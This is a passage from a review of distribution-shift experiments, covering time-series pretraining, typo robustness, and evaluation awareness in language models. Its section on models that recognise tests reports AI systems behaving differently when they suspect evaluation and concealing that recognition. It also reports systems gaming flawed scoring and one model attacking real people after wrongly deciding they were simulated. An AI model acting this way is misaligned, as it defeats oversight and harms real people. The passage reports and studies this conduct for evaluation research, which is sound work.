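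The studies of images compare synthetic and natural shifts across many models. Hao, Seña and De Jesus (2026), in *Is Spectral Predictability Enough?*, instead took one hypothesis from an ideal synthetic test to real data. They wanted to know how to choose synthetic series for pretraining a forecasting model when real data are scarce. The hypothesis was that the synthetic series should be as regular as the series the model will have to forecast. They measured regularity by spectral predictability:

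$$\Omega = 1 - H_{norm}$$

$H_{norm}$ is the entropy of the signal's power spectrum, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It is high when the signal's energy is spread over many frequencies. $\Omega$ is 1 for a perfectly periodic signal and 0 for white noise.

In the ideal test, both the pretraining series and the target were synthetic. The real test used ETTm1, a standard benchmark of readings from an electricity transformer. The table shows how much pretraining reduced forecasting error for three kinds of network. Negative numbers mean pretraining made the forecasts worse.

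| Target | Pretraining series | LSTM | PatchTST | TCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Chosen by Ω | 46.8% | 1.3% | −2.5% |
| Synthetic | Random Ω | 46.7% | −3.4% | 6.4% |
| Real | Sine waves with noise, set Ω | 3.3% | 6.0% | −2.3% |
| Real | Chaotic systems, same Ω | −10.5% | −14.7% | −14.5% |

The 46.8% does not strongly support the hypothesis, because series with a random $\Omega$ (the row below) did just as well. Synthetic pretraining helped the LSTM, but choosing the series by $\Omega$ added almost nothing. Hao and colleagues also call the first row "matched", although they describe the pretraining series as having an $\Omega$ of 0.7 and the target an $\Omega$ of 0.3. When they reversed this gap, the LSTM's error rose by 65.7% while PatchTST's fell by 86.4%, so the effect of $\Omega$ depended on the network even under ideal conditions.

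On the real data, sine waves with noise reduced error by an average of 2.3% and the chaotic series increased it by 13.2%. If $\Omega$ determined the benefit, two sources with the same $\Omega$ should help or harm in the same cases. They agreed on the direction in 53% of 168 cases, about as often as expected by chance, and the correlation between their effects was −0.02.

The pretraining series had an $\Omega$ of roughly 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 whichever benchmark channel was the target, while the channels' own values ranged from 0.36 to 0.76. Many of the "matched" series were therefore matched to each other but not to their target. In a more direct test of the hypothesis, with sine waves plus noise as the pretraining series, a smaller gap in $\Omega$ did not bring a larger benefit (the correlation was 0.02).

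The controlled test used one simple kind of generator, which kept most other properties of the series fixed. The chaotic series had sharp jumps that the transformer readings lack, and Hao and colleagues suggest that these jumps caused the harm. If they are right, the controlled test excluded the property that mattered most in practice. The study covers one real benchmark with three training runs per setting, which is enough to show that the rule can fail but not to estimate how often.

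### Training data that nobody can list

It is often unclear whether a test of a large language model involves a shift at all, because nobody can say exactly what lies outside the model's training data. The same problem arose earlier with images. Pretraining a large network on about a billion Instagram pictures cut its error on ImageNet-R, a test set of artistic renditions, from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram contains many artistic renditions, so the network may have trained on the kinds of picture that were supposed to be new. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on a larger version of ImageNet, whose collectors had tried to exclude such pictures, reduced error by only about one percentage point.

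For language models, researchers can use a substitute such as similarity to a reference text, as Deng and colleagues did in their graded test with fiction. But this doesn't show that the model has never seen similar material. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) instead studied a small model whose training data they knew, then looked for the same internal pattern in a large one.

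The small model had 25 million parameters and was trained only on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain practically no spelling mistakes. Suresh and colleagues could therefore be fairly sure that typos were new to the model, and they controlled the size of the shift by changing the share of words with typos. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of features from a large set. As the share of misspelled words rose from zero to 100%, the number of active features rose steadily by nearly 30%.

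Adding typos to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, also raised the number of active features in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. This is some evidence that a mechanism carries over from a toy model to a much larger one. But typos are common on the internet, so they can't be as new to Llama as they were to the toy model. The toy model was also designed to read text one character at a time, so that a typo couldn't change how the text was divided into units. Llama reads text in larger pieces, and a typo can change how the text is divided, so the extra features may partly reflect that change rather than unfamiliarity.

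The effect on accuracy differed widely between models. The second and third columns give MMLU accuracy without typos and with typos in 5% of the words.

| Model | No typos | 5% of words misspelled | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% | 4.8 |

All three models became less accurate, but Llama lost more than three times as many points as GPT-5-thinking-nano, so one model's drop in accuracy would be a poor estimate of another's. Some typos may also have made questions ambiguous, in which case any reader would show part of the drop.

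### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also detect that a test is artificial and behave differently as a result. The test then introduces a shift from deployment in addition to the one the experimenter intended.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

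A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic's own audit found signs in 43% of transcripts that Mythos 5.2 took the situation for a test and let this influence a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, these percentages don't show whether the influence made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

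Models can also recognise a test without saying so in their written reasoning. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. Counting how often models mention a test may therefore make recognition appear to fall when it is rising.

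Researchers can use a controlled shift to measure how a model's awareness of testing affects its behaviour. In a tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single task, and peralice chose the line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier work. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described a similar effect from the safety lab Apollo Research, where removing a model's awareness of testing increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

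Recognising a trap can also change how models rank. On a benchmark of tasks that tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and peralice judged that the two models exploit weak scoring about equally often. If so, the benchmark partly measured how well a model recognises a trap.

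A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts a controlled comparison less when both conditions look equally artificial, because it may then affect both scores by a similar amount. Højmark and colleagues gave the same tasks to two copies of a model that differed only in what they believed about the grader, so recognising the test can't easily explain why the copies behaved differently. Recognition is a more serious confound when the shift itself makes a task look strange. A capable model might treat a puzzle with renamed moves as a test and the original as ordinary work, and the difference between its scores would then partly reflect that belief.

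A model may also be wrong about whether it is in a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI cybersecurity test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Dismissing such behaviour because "the model knew it was a test" assumes that the model would recognise a real situation, which it failed to do in the original incident.

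### Small models and frontier systems

Most of the models trained from scratch on symbolic tasks were far smaller than those people use, yet some of the conclusions are about language models in general. For example, Zhao and colleagues used results from DataAlchemy to claim that chain-of-thought reasoning is a mirage. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. The problem had been open since 1991, so the training data couldn't have contained a proof to reproduce. The strongest systems can sometimes combine what they have learned into something new, even if small models fail to combine two operations on letters.

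A proof doesn't show how far the problem was from the training data. Each step may have been familiar even though the whole argument was new, and the theory of Liang and colleagues predicts that written steps should help in that case. One success is also enough for a proof if a system can make many attempts and a program can check them, whereas a controlled test usually measures average performance across attempts. A system could therefore prove a famous theorem and still lose several points on a benchmark when the questions contain typos.

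Experiments on small models may identify a real mechanism without showing where it starts to matter. When their small transformers failed to answer directly on new chains of operations, Ramesh and colleagues attributed the failure to the limited number of layers. Frontier models also have a limited number of layers, but 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that any previously tested model could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes. The limit may still exist, but nobody could have worked out where it now lies from a model trained on strings of six symbols.

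The ranking of training methods can also change with model size. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, RL mostly beat SFT with larger models but lost with a smaller one, so an experiment on the smaller model alone would have favoured the wrong method for the larger ones. Repeating a controlled shift at several model sizes shows whether the difference between methods is growing, shrinking or about to reverse.
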